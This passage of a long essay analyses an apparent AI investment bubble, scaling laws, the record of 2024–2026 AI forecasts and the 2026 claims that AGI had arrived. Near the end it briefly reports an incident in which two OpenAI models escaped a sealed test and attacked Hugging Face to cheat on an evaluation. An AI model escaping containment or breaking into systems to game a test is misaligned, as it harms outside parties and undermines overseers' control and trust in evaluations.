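*Inexperienced investors* are more likely to buy because others are buying. The early money came largely from venture capital firms and technology companies, which should be less prone to this. Public listings bring in ordinary savers, as well as index funds that buy whatever is in the index. However, an adviser to wealthy people told the *Financial Times* that no client had shown interest in OpenAI's latest round. Of the four conditions, this one has the least evidence.

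A strong story persuades many people to expect the same future at once. After Charles Lindbergh flew across the Atlantic in 1927, investors rushed to buy aviation shares. AGI is an even stronger story because it promises to improve every industry. Masayoshi Son, whose company SoftBank led OpenAI's 2025 round, said at the launch of Stargate that AGI was coming "very, very soon". Charts also support the story. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes investors poring over METR's graph of how long a task AI can complete, while companies spend hundreds of billions on data centres in the hope of keeping the line rising.

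Uncertainty and a strong story are clearly present, and single-technology firms have just gone public. The evidence about inexperienced investors is mixed. Together, these conditions make a bubble more likely, but whether prices are too high depends on what the companies will earn.

### The finances in late 2026

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation | About $1.4 trillion on the stock market | $1.25 trillion sought from investors |
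| Revenue | $17 billion in the third quarter | $35 billion expected for 2026 |
| Operating loss, third quarter | $567 million | About $13.5 billion, including pay in shares |

*Fortune* reported Anthropic's quarterly revenue from the company's securities filing of November 2. At that rate, Anthropic would take in $68 billion a year, and its market value is about 21 times that amount. The valuation OpenAI is seeking is about 36 times its expected 2026 revenue. OpenAI has told investors that its revenue will triple to $105 billion in 2027.

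Prices like these make sense only if revenue keeps growing fast. Anthropic's filing also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, or a little over three years' worth if revenue quadrupled. The company has therefore signed contracts based on a forecast of rapid growth, an example of what van Lente describes as a promise becoming a requirement.

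The case against a bubble rests partly on Anthropic's accounts, which show that quarterly revenue grew twelvefold in a year, from $1.4 billion, with an operating loss of only about 3% of revenue. Growth slowed to 47% in the third quarter, but at that rate revenue would still more than quadruple in a year. OpenAI says it has 1.2 billion weekly users. The makers of expert systems in the 1980s had no comparable revenue growth or number of users.

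This is strong evidence that the boom rests on more than talk, but weaker evidence that the prices are justified. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay for what they use, and they can cut back at once or switch to a cheaper rival. Even if a technology is extremely useful, competition can pass most of the benefit on to customers.

### What a crash would show

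For the same reason, a crash would not show that the technology had failed. A hypothetical company with revenue of $20 billion a year might expect sixfold growth in three years and sign contracts that will then cost it $100 billion a year. If revenue grows only fourfold, to $80 billion, the company cannot pay its bills and its shares collapse, even though customers are spending four times as much as before.

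Share prices are an unreliable guide to progress in AI because they also depend on interest rates, debt and competition. Aviation shares collapsed after 1929, but aircraft went on to transform travel. If AI shares fell, people would need to look at AI systems to learn whether they had stopped improving. Rising share prices also don't show that AGI is near, since investors can make a lot of money from software that never becomes generally intelligent.

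A crash would still matter for forecasts, because progress in AI now costs so much.

### How computing power buys capability

A language model's *loss* measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. If the model gives the correct next *token* (a word or part of a word) a probability p, the loss for that token is −ln p, and researchers average this over the whole text. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

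In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published *scaling laws*, which describe how loss falls as developers use larger models, more data and more computing power. For computing power the law has roughly this form:

loss = constant × (computing power)^−0.05

Ten times as much computing power multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, which is a reduction of about 11%. A hundred times as much reduces the loss by about 21%, and halving it would take about a million (2²⁰) times as much.

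The returns from scaling are poor but unusually predictable, which makes it much easier to raise money. Before building the computer, a company could tell investors roughly how much a model's loss, or prediction error, would fall. Altman went further, writing that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. But the scaling law predicts only loss, and nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

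The case for investing in AI also looked weaker for a time. In late 2024 news outlets declared scaling dead, and GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, disappointed many people, as Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts.

### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported the loss of the company's main models since GPT-3.5 on a sample of its own code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that the models assigned to the correct next token rose from about 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

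The loss fell very unevenly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

If spending on processors were the only cause, the scaling law would show how much more computing power OpenAI needed. Starting from a loss of 0.90, a fall of 0.022 in a year requires about 1.6 times as much:

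(0.900 / 0.878)²⁰ ≈ 1.6

A fall of 0.156 requires about 45 times as much:

(0.900 / 0.744)²⁰ ≈ 45

This is only a rough guide, because the exponent comes from older models and different text, and some of the loss is unpredictability that no model could remove. But a 45-fold increase in a company's computing power in one year would be extraordinary, and a steady rise in spending would not produce a sudden bend in the line, so better methods must account for much of the improvement.

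OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and computing, and to a smaller extent to AI automating the work. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong post, suggests instead that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years. On this account, the company then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, using computing power it already had. If so, it was partly clearing a backlog, and the new pace might not last.

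The flat years before 2026 are further evidence that money alone does not lower the loss. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 differed little from GPT-4, released nearly three years earlier, though OpenAI raised tens of billions of dollars in between. The measurements may exaggerate the contrast between these years and the steep fall that followed. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could have hidden some earlier progress, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. But the tokenization change came about two years before the bend, so it cannot easily explain the steep fall.

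Nor was AI standing still while the loss was flat. After learning to predict text, models go through *reinforcement learning*, in which they attempt tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a good score. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, now Anthropic's chief science officer, stresses that loss leaves this stage out. His comparison of OpenAI's models, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, shows how much it can matter:

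| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher on an index that combines many tests. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that difference to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but is less capable. Developers had therefore found a second way to improve models by spending more, and it depended on a new idea about training as well as on more processors.

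### When a prediction helps to bring itself about

Investment is one cause of AI progress, though not the only one. It pays for processors and for the researchers and experiments that produce better methods. Claims that strong AI is near can attract investment and so speed up the predicted progress, which makes it harder to tell whether the claims come from evidence or from money.

Some invented numbers show how. Suppose the chance of AGI within ten years is 30% if investors keep paying for very large computers and 10% if they do not, and that they are equally likely to do either. The overall chance is 20%. A famous executive then says that AGI is near. The executive would have said so whatever the evidence, so a listener learns nothing from the statement itself. But it raises the chance of continued funding from 50% to 80%, and the chance of AGI becomes:

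0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10% = 26%

A claim that strong AI is near can attract investment that makes it more likely to come true, even if the claim doesn't track the evidence. Critics would be right to call such a claim hype, though it might later turn out to be correct.

This works only if the method improves with more money. In the 1980s, Japan's government and many large companies also funded the AI they had been promised, but paying people to write more rules did not give programs common sense. Deep learning has improved much more with funding, and investors can see this. Those who follow METR's graph are reacting to measurements of what the systems do, so part of the investment is a response to evidence.

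Conversely, if a crash cut the chance of continued funding to 20%, the chance of AGI within ten years would fall to 14%, even if nobody had found anything wrong with the technology.

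## Forecasts from 2024 and 2025 compared with what happened

Many of the predictions people made about AI in 2024 and 2025 can now be checked. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of them by group. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated the pace of progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders mostly overestimated it slightly, as what they expected within six months took between six and eighteen.

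| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
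| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. LiveCodeBench Pro tests programming. METR's *time horizon* is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time (or 50%, in the better-known version). Annualised revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

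Todd's own forecasts were higher than most and still too low, for two reasons. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also took percentages too literally. Test scores tend to follow an S-curve, so a fairer measure of progress is the odds of solving a problem:

odds = score / (100% − score)

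Going from 2% to 4% doubles the odds, while going from 10% to 12% raises them by less than a quarter.

Even with this correction, forecasting is hard because an extrapolation depends on where the trend is assumed to start. The best FrontierMath score was 2% in late 2024, 24% after OpenAI announced its o3 model, and about 41% at the end of 2025. The odds of solving a problem rose by a factor of 34 from the 2% score, but by only 2.2 from the 24% score. Repeating those increases for another year would give scores of 96% and 60%, respectively.

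Todd is partly assessing his own side's forecasts. In March 2025 he argued that AGI had a significant chance of arriving by 2030, and critics accused him of repeating company hype, so a finding that hype was rare suits him. But he reports his own misses, and he admits that his forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' annualised revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too high, although it is still within the range he gave. The choice of questions matters more than his stake in the result. Many questions came from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, and forecasters can only be scored on things that somebody measures, which are often tests that companies work hard to do well on. A few models also set most of the records, so five results that beat the forecasts are much less than five independent pieces of evidence.

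### The forecasts for 2025 alone

Epoch AI's review of forecasts for 2025 gives a less one-sided picture. The 421 forecasters had answered a survey by a group called the AI Digest, and Epoch AI compared their median answers with the results:

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
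| SWE-bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench: hacking contests | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

These forecasters were unusually keen on AI. Most had come through the AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Their success in forecasting benchmark results therefore supports Todd's ranking, in which people who expected fast progress did best. But their forecasts were about right, whereas Todd found that almost everyone had expected progress to be slower than it was.

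The main reason is probably that the tests improved about as fast as enthusiasts expected in 2025 and faster than they expected in 2026. In August 2025, Todd forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026, which was lower than the 40% that the survey's median forecaster had expected for the end of 2025. The date of scoring also matters. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of public statements, judged that most of the statements about 2025 had overestimated AI. It adds that people who make striking short-range predictions are more likely to be optimists, a selection effect that also appears in older collections of forecasts.

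The enthusiasts' worst error was in forecasting revenue. Many of those who explained their forecasts had assumed that revenue would double or triple each year, but it grew about 4.8-fold in a year. OpenAI also raised its rating of its models' usefulness for biological, chemical and similar weapons to "high", which the enthusiasts had given only a 30% chance.

### Mathematics

The largest miss was in mathematics. Katja Grace's fourth survey of AI researchers, from December 2024, asked when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of these seven problems, and people had solved only one. Todd reports that the median answer was about 2054.

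OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier-Stokes problem in September 2026, 21 months after the survey. The problem asks whether the equations for the flow of liquids and gases always have smooth solutions in three dimensions. In November, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and is also one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems.

The researchers were not alone. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gives the median view of a panel of experts in late 2025, which was a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. If the chance is the same every year, that works out at about 6% a year:

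1 − 0.4^(1/15) ≈ 0.06

Todd put the chance of a solution by December 2027 at 7%.

Even in the summer of 2026, the evidence of AI's ability in mathematics was mixed. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a well-known geometry conjecture about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart. In June, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reported that the best model had solved six of ten new research problems, fewer than top mathematicians could. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded on July 3, Wiblin (2026) was a little surprised that AI had not achieved more in mathematics. At the end of July, AI had solved three of the 50 unsolved problems in a separate FrontierMath collection, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). By October, AI had solved hundreds of open problems.

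A few people did expect something like this. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said that world-class AI mathematicians were likely within a year, which Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy". In 2024 Aidan McLau had given a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* correctly marks this as false, but marking forecasts only as right or wrong by their deadline hides how far off they were. McLau's date was only nine months too early, while the researchers' median was about 28 years too late.

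The survey suggests that many researchers had no worked-out view behind their date. Their 50% date for HLMI was 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), so they expected machines to outdo human workers at every task twelve years before AI solved a problem of this rank. Both dates could be right, because a machine could match every mathematician and still fail at a problem that had defeated them all. But twelve years is a long time if cheap machines of that quality are working in large numbers. Perhaps respondents picked a distant year because the problems sounded extremely hard, which is how Scott Alexander explained other dates in these surveys.

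The 2054 forecast was a much bigger mistake than the optimists made, though a late date can seem responsible when the evidence is thin. Governments or universities that planned around it would have been badly unprepared. Experts' other dates aren't necessarily wrong by as much. Subtracting the same 28 years from 2042 would put HLMI in 2014.

Mathematics suits reinforcement learning unusually well because a program can often check whether an answer is correct. The result in geometry also shows that solving a hard problem may take less originality than people assume. According to Wiblin, the model listed the possible ways to disprove the conjecture and worked through them until one succeeded. It used a technique from a distant branch of mathematics, and the argument was so laborious that a mathematician who had started it gave up.

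In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem whose solution nobody could sensibly predict a date for, because it required an insight. If broad knowledge and long searches can sometimes replace insight, more computing power can bring solutions to such problems closer. The same might be true of whatever AGI still lacks, although a proposal for general intelligence is harder to check than a proof.

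### AI 2027 and its revisions

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario with checkable numbers. In it, AI takes over programming at the leading company around the start of 2027, speeds up AI research and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. Kokotajlo and his colleagues thought reality would probably be somewhat slower. Their rough median for an AI that could do all the coding of a top company's best engineer was 2028.

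They have since compared the scenario with events. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), they estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario allowed 21 months from publication to the start of 2027, so at that pace the same point would come after:

21 / 0.65 ≈ 32 months, or about the end of 2027

In August 2026, the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. At 75%, the wait would be 28 months, ending in the summer of 2027.

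A single figure for pace hides large differences between predictions. The scenario had the leading company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Its forecast for the best score on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025 was 85%, and the actual best was 74.5%. It also had China merging its AI projects under state control by mid-2026, but there was no sign of that. The overall figure depends on the averaging method as well. In the February grading, averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while counting each prediction separately gave 75% to 84%, partly because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power.

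The AI 2027 team moved its forecasts later during 2025. By February 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding was 2029, and his co-author Eli Lifland's was in the early 2030s. In August the team moved its forecasts slightly earlier. Some newspapers presented the 2025 change as a retreat, and AI Futures Project replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the coverage contained substantial errors.

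Part of the delay came from correcting a flaw in their first model, which didn't account for AI research getting harder as the easy improvements run out. The correction added one to two years. It was prompted by an argument rather than new results from AI, but it is still the kind of revision one would hope for from people trying to get the answer right.

Their newer method is simple enough to work through. *Uplift* is the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, so an uplift of 1 means no help at all. Kokotajlo assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that AI can replace a company's programmers when uplift reaches 20. If uplift is now u, the wait is:

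months = 5 × log₂(19 / (u − 1))

The answer depends heavily on the present value, which nobody has measured well. Counting from August 2026:

| Uplift now | Source | Wait | Coding automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Top of the range in a METR study, which METR thinks is too low | 33 months | Spring 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | 21 months | Spring 2028 |
| 4 | Average in a survey of Anthropic's staff | 13 months | Autumn 2027 |

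Kokotajlo was struck that this method gave roughly the same date as two others, one based on revenue and one on METR's time horizons. But he chose the inputs for all three, and the authors acknowledge in the update that they may have leaned unconsciously towards what they already believed. The agreement should therefore add only a little confidence.

The group still does well at matching its claims to the evidence. It published numerical predictions, reported where they were wrong, and moved its dates both earlier and later. That is a good reason to take its forecasts seriously, although its most important prediction, that automated coding will lead quickly to superintelligence, has not yet been tested.

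### Before and after GPT-5

Wider opinion also swung. OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, raised expectations in late 2024 and early 2025, but GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the predicted date for AGI moved from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033 a year later (Wiblin 2026, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*), so the expected wait grew from six and a half years to nearly eight.

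The measurements moved much less. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines about 40 tests, shows two to three times faster progress since September 2024 than before, with GPT-5 exactly on the trend. *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (Zvi, 2025) made a similar case a month after GPT-5's release. One reader, Thane Ruthenis, agreed that progress was rapid but was surer than ever that language models would not lead to AGI.

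Ruthenis's reply shows why forecasts could change even though the trend was steady. Wiblin gives two reasons for later dates that had little to do with the disappointment over GPT-5. First, many people had hoped that training on mathematics and code would make models good at everyday tasks such as booking a flight, but it mostly hadn't. Second, analysts estimated that over two thirds of the reasoning models' improvement came from longer thinking, which is expensive every time someone asks a question.

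The first reason has held up better than the second. By July 2026 Wiblin had largely withdrawn the point about cost, because a new analysis found that AI's cost on METR's tasks had stayed at about 3% of what a person would charge, even as the tasks grew longer.

Opinion turned again when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 late in 2025. In October the programmer Andrej Karpathy had called AI agents "slop" and thought good ones were a decade away. Two months later he wrote that he had never felt so far behind in his profession. It is tempting to put this down to mood, since no new kind of method had appeared, but steady progress can make a tool useful quite suddenly. Suppose a job has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes the job 13% of the time, and one that gets each step right 99.5% of the time finishes it 61% of the time:

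0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13 and 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

People who judged AI by whether they could hand work to it were right to notice a jump, though any who had taken the months before it as a sign that progress had stopped were mistaken. In 2026 Wiblin moved his own forecast dates about a year earlier, which he thinks was typical of people who follow the subject closely.

### What the companies predicted

Company leaders look worse in lists of famous predictions than in Todd's scoring. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions by September, and only one had come true, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The four misses were Hinton's prediction about radiologists and claims about 2025 by Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman. But the site features the most publicized claims, which tend to be the boldest.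 The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that ends with about ten predictions, counts 33 of its 69 predictions as correct and another 13 as partly correct.

Amodei's mistaken forecast fits Todd's rule. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That was wrong, but by mid-2026 Anthropic reported that Claude wrote 80% of the code the company added to its own software. His forecast was at least a year too early, and it was too broad because he did not limit it to Anthropic.

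Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. In 2025 he said that superintelligence, which he defined as AI smarter than any human at anything, would come that year or "next year for sure". As of December 2026, it has not arrived.

Predictions that extended a measured trend did better. In 2025 Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, forecast that models would work alone for an eight-hour day by mid-2026. By July 2026 the best models were completing many software tasks that take a person 12 to 24 hours. Schrittwieser had as much financial interest in the outcome as a chief executive, but he gave a specific quantity and date.

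The most important company forecast is nearly due. In 2025 Anthropic said it expected "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027, meaning AI that could match or exceed Nobel laureates in most disciplines and use every digital tool a person uses at work. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance at about 6%. The forecast looked roughly two years ahead, so if it were late in the same proportion as Todd's six-month forecasts, powerful AI would arrive between 2027 and about 2031. Nobody has shown that delays scale this way for forecasts that look so far ahead, and the rule failed badly for driverless cars.

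In October 2025, OpenAI set a goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and that September it said it had succeeded. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Because OpenAI itself decides what counts as an intern, the data it published in November 2026 are more useful than its claim of success. The data cover research tasks that staff gave to AI agents. The agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help in October, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

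Models succeed 50% of the time on METR software tasks that take people 12 to 24 hours. On OpenAI's real research tasks, they succeeded slightly less than 50% of the time when the work took people about three hours. The comparison is rough because the two sets differ in subject and in how people estimated the times, but a gap of four to eight times suggests that tidy tests considerably overstate what models can do. Models are also improving quickly on the real tasks, where their success rate doubled in seven months.

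### Paid work and the economy

The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for. An agent's score is the share of its results that are at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra.

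Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, predicted in 2025 that by 2026 AI could probably do any job on the other side of a screen better, faster and more cheaply than a person. The score counts against this forecast, since the best model still falls short on more than half of these projects. But the odds of success rose 27-fold in 13 months, close to the growth on FrontierMath, so progress has not been confined to mathematics and code.

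AI has improved more slowly on ordinary office tasks. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers judged AI output on more than 6,000 written tasks from many occupations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, success rose from roughly 60% in spring 2024 to just over 70% in summer 2025. If the trend continues, models will do most such tasks to a barely sufficient standard 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. The improvement looks broad and fairly steady.

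The effect on the whole economy is still hard to see. Todd says there has been no large change in GDP or employment, as he and most other forecasters had expected. A rough calculation shows why. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) lists productivity gains of 14% to 26% in customer support and software development. If AI helped with 5.7% of all work and raised productivity by that much wherever it was used, total output would rise by:

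0.057 × 14% ≈ 0.8% to 0.057 × 26% ≈ 1.5%

A gain of that size, spread over several years, would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. Some groups may already have felt the change. The number of employed American software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20% since 2024, while the number of older developers has grown.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that AI capabilities and their economic effects advance at different speeds. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing better AI methods, developing products, and adopting those products across the economy. Adoption is slow because organisations have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around them, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect transformative effects from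 AI to take decades too.

There is good evidence for the delay they describe. In nearly every business department, under 10% of firms have adopted AI agents. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), relaying Ars Technica, describes a study in which programmers with AI agents produced more code but no more finished software, because people still had to review all the code. But generative AI reached half the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet, and AI companies' revenue exceeded nearly every forecast. Customers evidently find AI worth paying for well before they have reorganised their businesses.

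If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, AI would have barely affected GDP by now whether AGI was two years away or thirty. People who expect AGI soon also predicted little effect by now. The small economic effects so far are therefore good evidence against predictions that AI would transform the economy by 2026, but very weak evidence about when AGI will come.

### From test scores to a date for AGI

High test scores have a similar weakness as evidence about when AGI will arrive. In the forecasts for 2025, people who disagreed about AGI often predicted similar scores. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who expected AGI around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is decades away. They differ mainly over how much a high score shows about progress toward AGI.

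AGI also requires many abilities, so it arrives only when the last of them does. If AI reaches human level at mathematics in 2026, programming in 2027 and running a business in 2040, AGI arrives in 2040. It would still arrive in 2040 if mathematics had taken until 2035. On this view, the proofs of 2026 removed one obstacle, but others may remain.

That account is complete only if the abilities are independent. If the same training methods improve several abilities, progress in one may be a sign of progress in others, and AI that speeds up AI research could bring all the dates forward. Wiblin considers this one of the main open questions. Nobody outside the companies knows how much training on problems with checkable answers improves a model at work where success is hard to judge.

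Results so far suggest that AI's progress on one kind of task is only loosely connected to its progress on others. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra made ten predictions for the year on her blog, five of which she thought 80% likely and five 20% likely. If her probabilities were right, about five of the ten should come true by December. By mid-August four had, on a generous count (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). AI had done far better at mathematics than she expected, and models had finished a Pokémon game. But no AI had clearly organised a child's birthday party from start to finish, and AI was still far from being able to plan a wedding for 100 guests. She warns that she chose tasks that were easy to specify, which are also easier for AI.

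The most useful evidence about AGI would come from the work that models do worst. Wiblin describes a café in Stockholm that an AI manages. The AI arranged electricity and hired two human baristas, but it also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that could not cook them, and within two months the café's bank balance had fallen from $18,000 to $2,000. One failure is weak evidence, since many new cafés run by people also fail. But if AI managers began to compete successfully with human ones, Wiblin would take it as strong evidence that AGI was close, because running a business requires many different abilities and nobody can check most of the decisions in advance.

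## The 2026 claims that general intelligence has arrived

In 2026 several prominent people said that machines had already reached or surpassed general intelligence, although no AI could yet run a café reliably.

| When | Who | Claim | Definition given | Speaker's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Four academics, writing in *Nature* | Language models already have general intelligence | Can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can | Academic reputation |
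| July | Elon Musk | "We are in the Singularity" | None | Owns an AI company, xAI |
| July | Sam Altman | "We are now, like, in the singularity" | None at the time | Runs OpenAI |
| September 3 | Greg Brockman | The AGI era has begun, perhaps with GPT-6 Astra | Left to users | President of OpenAI, which sells Astra |
| September 6 | Jensen Huang | "AGI has arrived" | None | Runs Nvidia, which sells the processors |

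The *singularity* usually means the point when machines improve themselves so fast that people can no longer predict or control what follows. Most accounts place it after AGI, so Musk and Altman made the larger claim first.

### The singularity statements

Musk had been saying something similar since the end of January, when he saw "the very early stages of the singularity" in Moltbook, a social network where AI agents posted messages to one another (Fortune, 2026). By July he had dropped the words "the very early stages". He was responding to news that included a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two OpenAI models had escaped from a sealed test and attacked the platform to cheat on an evaluation. Altman made his statement on a podcast days after OpenAI disclosed the incident.

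The break-in took skill, but it was poor evidence of a singularity. Brian Jackson, a technology analyst, said in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that the models were pursuing a task people had given them and that OpenAI could still shut them down. Jon Crowcroft, a Cambridge computer scientist quoted in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, blamed a badly built test environment.

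There was some evidence that AI was improving itself, which would be more relevant. Fried reports that Astra was the first OpenAI model whose training other models significantly helped to supervise. But according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), people still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computers.

Altman's version of the singularity is also hard to test. Kurzweil expected an unmistakable break around 2045, when people and computers would merge. In a 2025 essay, Altman described a gradual change during which daily life would still feel normal. It is hard to name an observation that would show, in a given year, that such a change had not begun.

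The neuroscientist Anil Seth told *Live Science* that people should not trust the feeling of having reached a turning point. If capability doubles every year, next year's gain will equal everything achieved so far, but the same would have been true ten years ago.

Musk's statements carry almost no weight as evidence, because he would probably have made them anyway. He said nearly the same thing about a website full of chatting bots as he did about a wave of new mathematics.

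### The September statements

Brockman was more careful than the headlines suggested. He told reporters "For me personally, I do think we're there", according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. But in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he called AGI "almost this blurry thing" and thought the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". Business Standard notes that OpenAI's launch materials made no formal claim to have reached AGI.

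His most concrete reason was computer use. Earlier AI agents could operate a program only if somebody had written a connector for it, and many programs have none. Astra can work from the screen with a mouse and keyboard, as a person does, so in principle it can use any software. That makes it more general than earlier agents, though it still failed more than a quarter of the tasks on the main test of computer use.

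OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that the company needed to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. Altman seemed less keen to claim it. Shortly before the launch, he said that AGI was "sort of" here, or close, and that a declaration of its arrival would have no significance.

Huang hedged his claim the least and gave the least support for it. He credited Astra's training on 100,000 Nvidia chips, after deleting a post that said 300,000. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that he promised 400,000 more processors in the same announcement, the day OpenAI's chief scientist was calling for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns. Roytburg's *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026) counts this as Huang's third declaration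 of AGI. In March, Huang's standard had been an AI building a billion-dollar company. He did not mention that standard this time, and nobody had yet seen an AI meet it.

Weeks earlier, Huang had dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*. That is consistent with his claim about AGI if AGI means something as modest as his March definition.

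Investors reacted mildly. On the next trading day Nvidia's shares fell 2%, while shares in CoreWeave, which rents computing power to OpenAI, rose 15%. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that real interest rates (rates after inflation) are a better guide than shares. By his rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of expected growth adds about one point to real rates, so they should rise by about eight points if investors think AI will soon raise growth by eight. They had risen by three or four since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres, and Astra hardly moved them.

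This is good evidence that investors did not expect explosive economic growth, but weaker evidence about AGI, because slow adoption would also keep rates low.

### The argument in *Nature*

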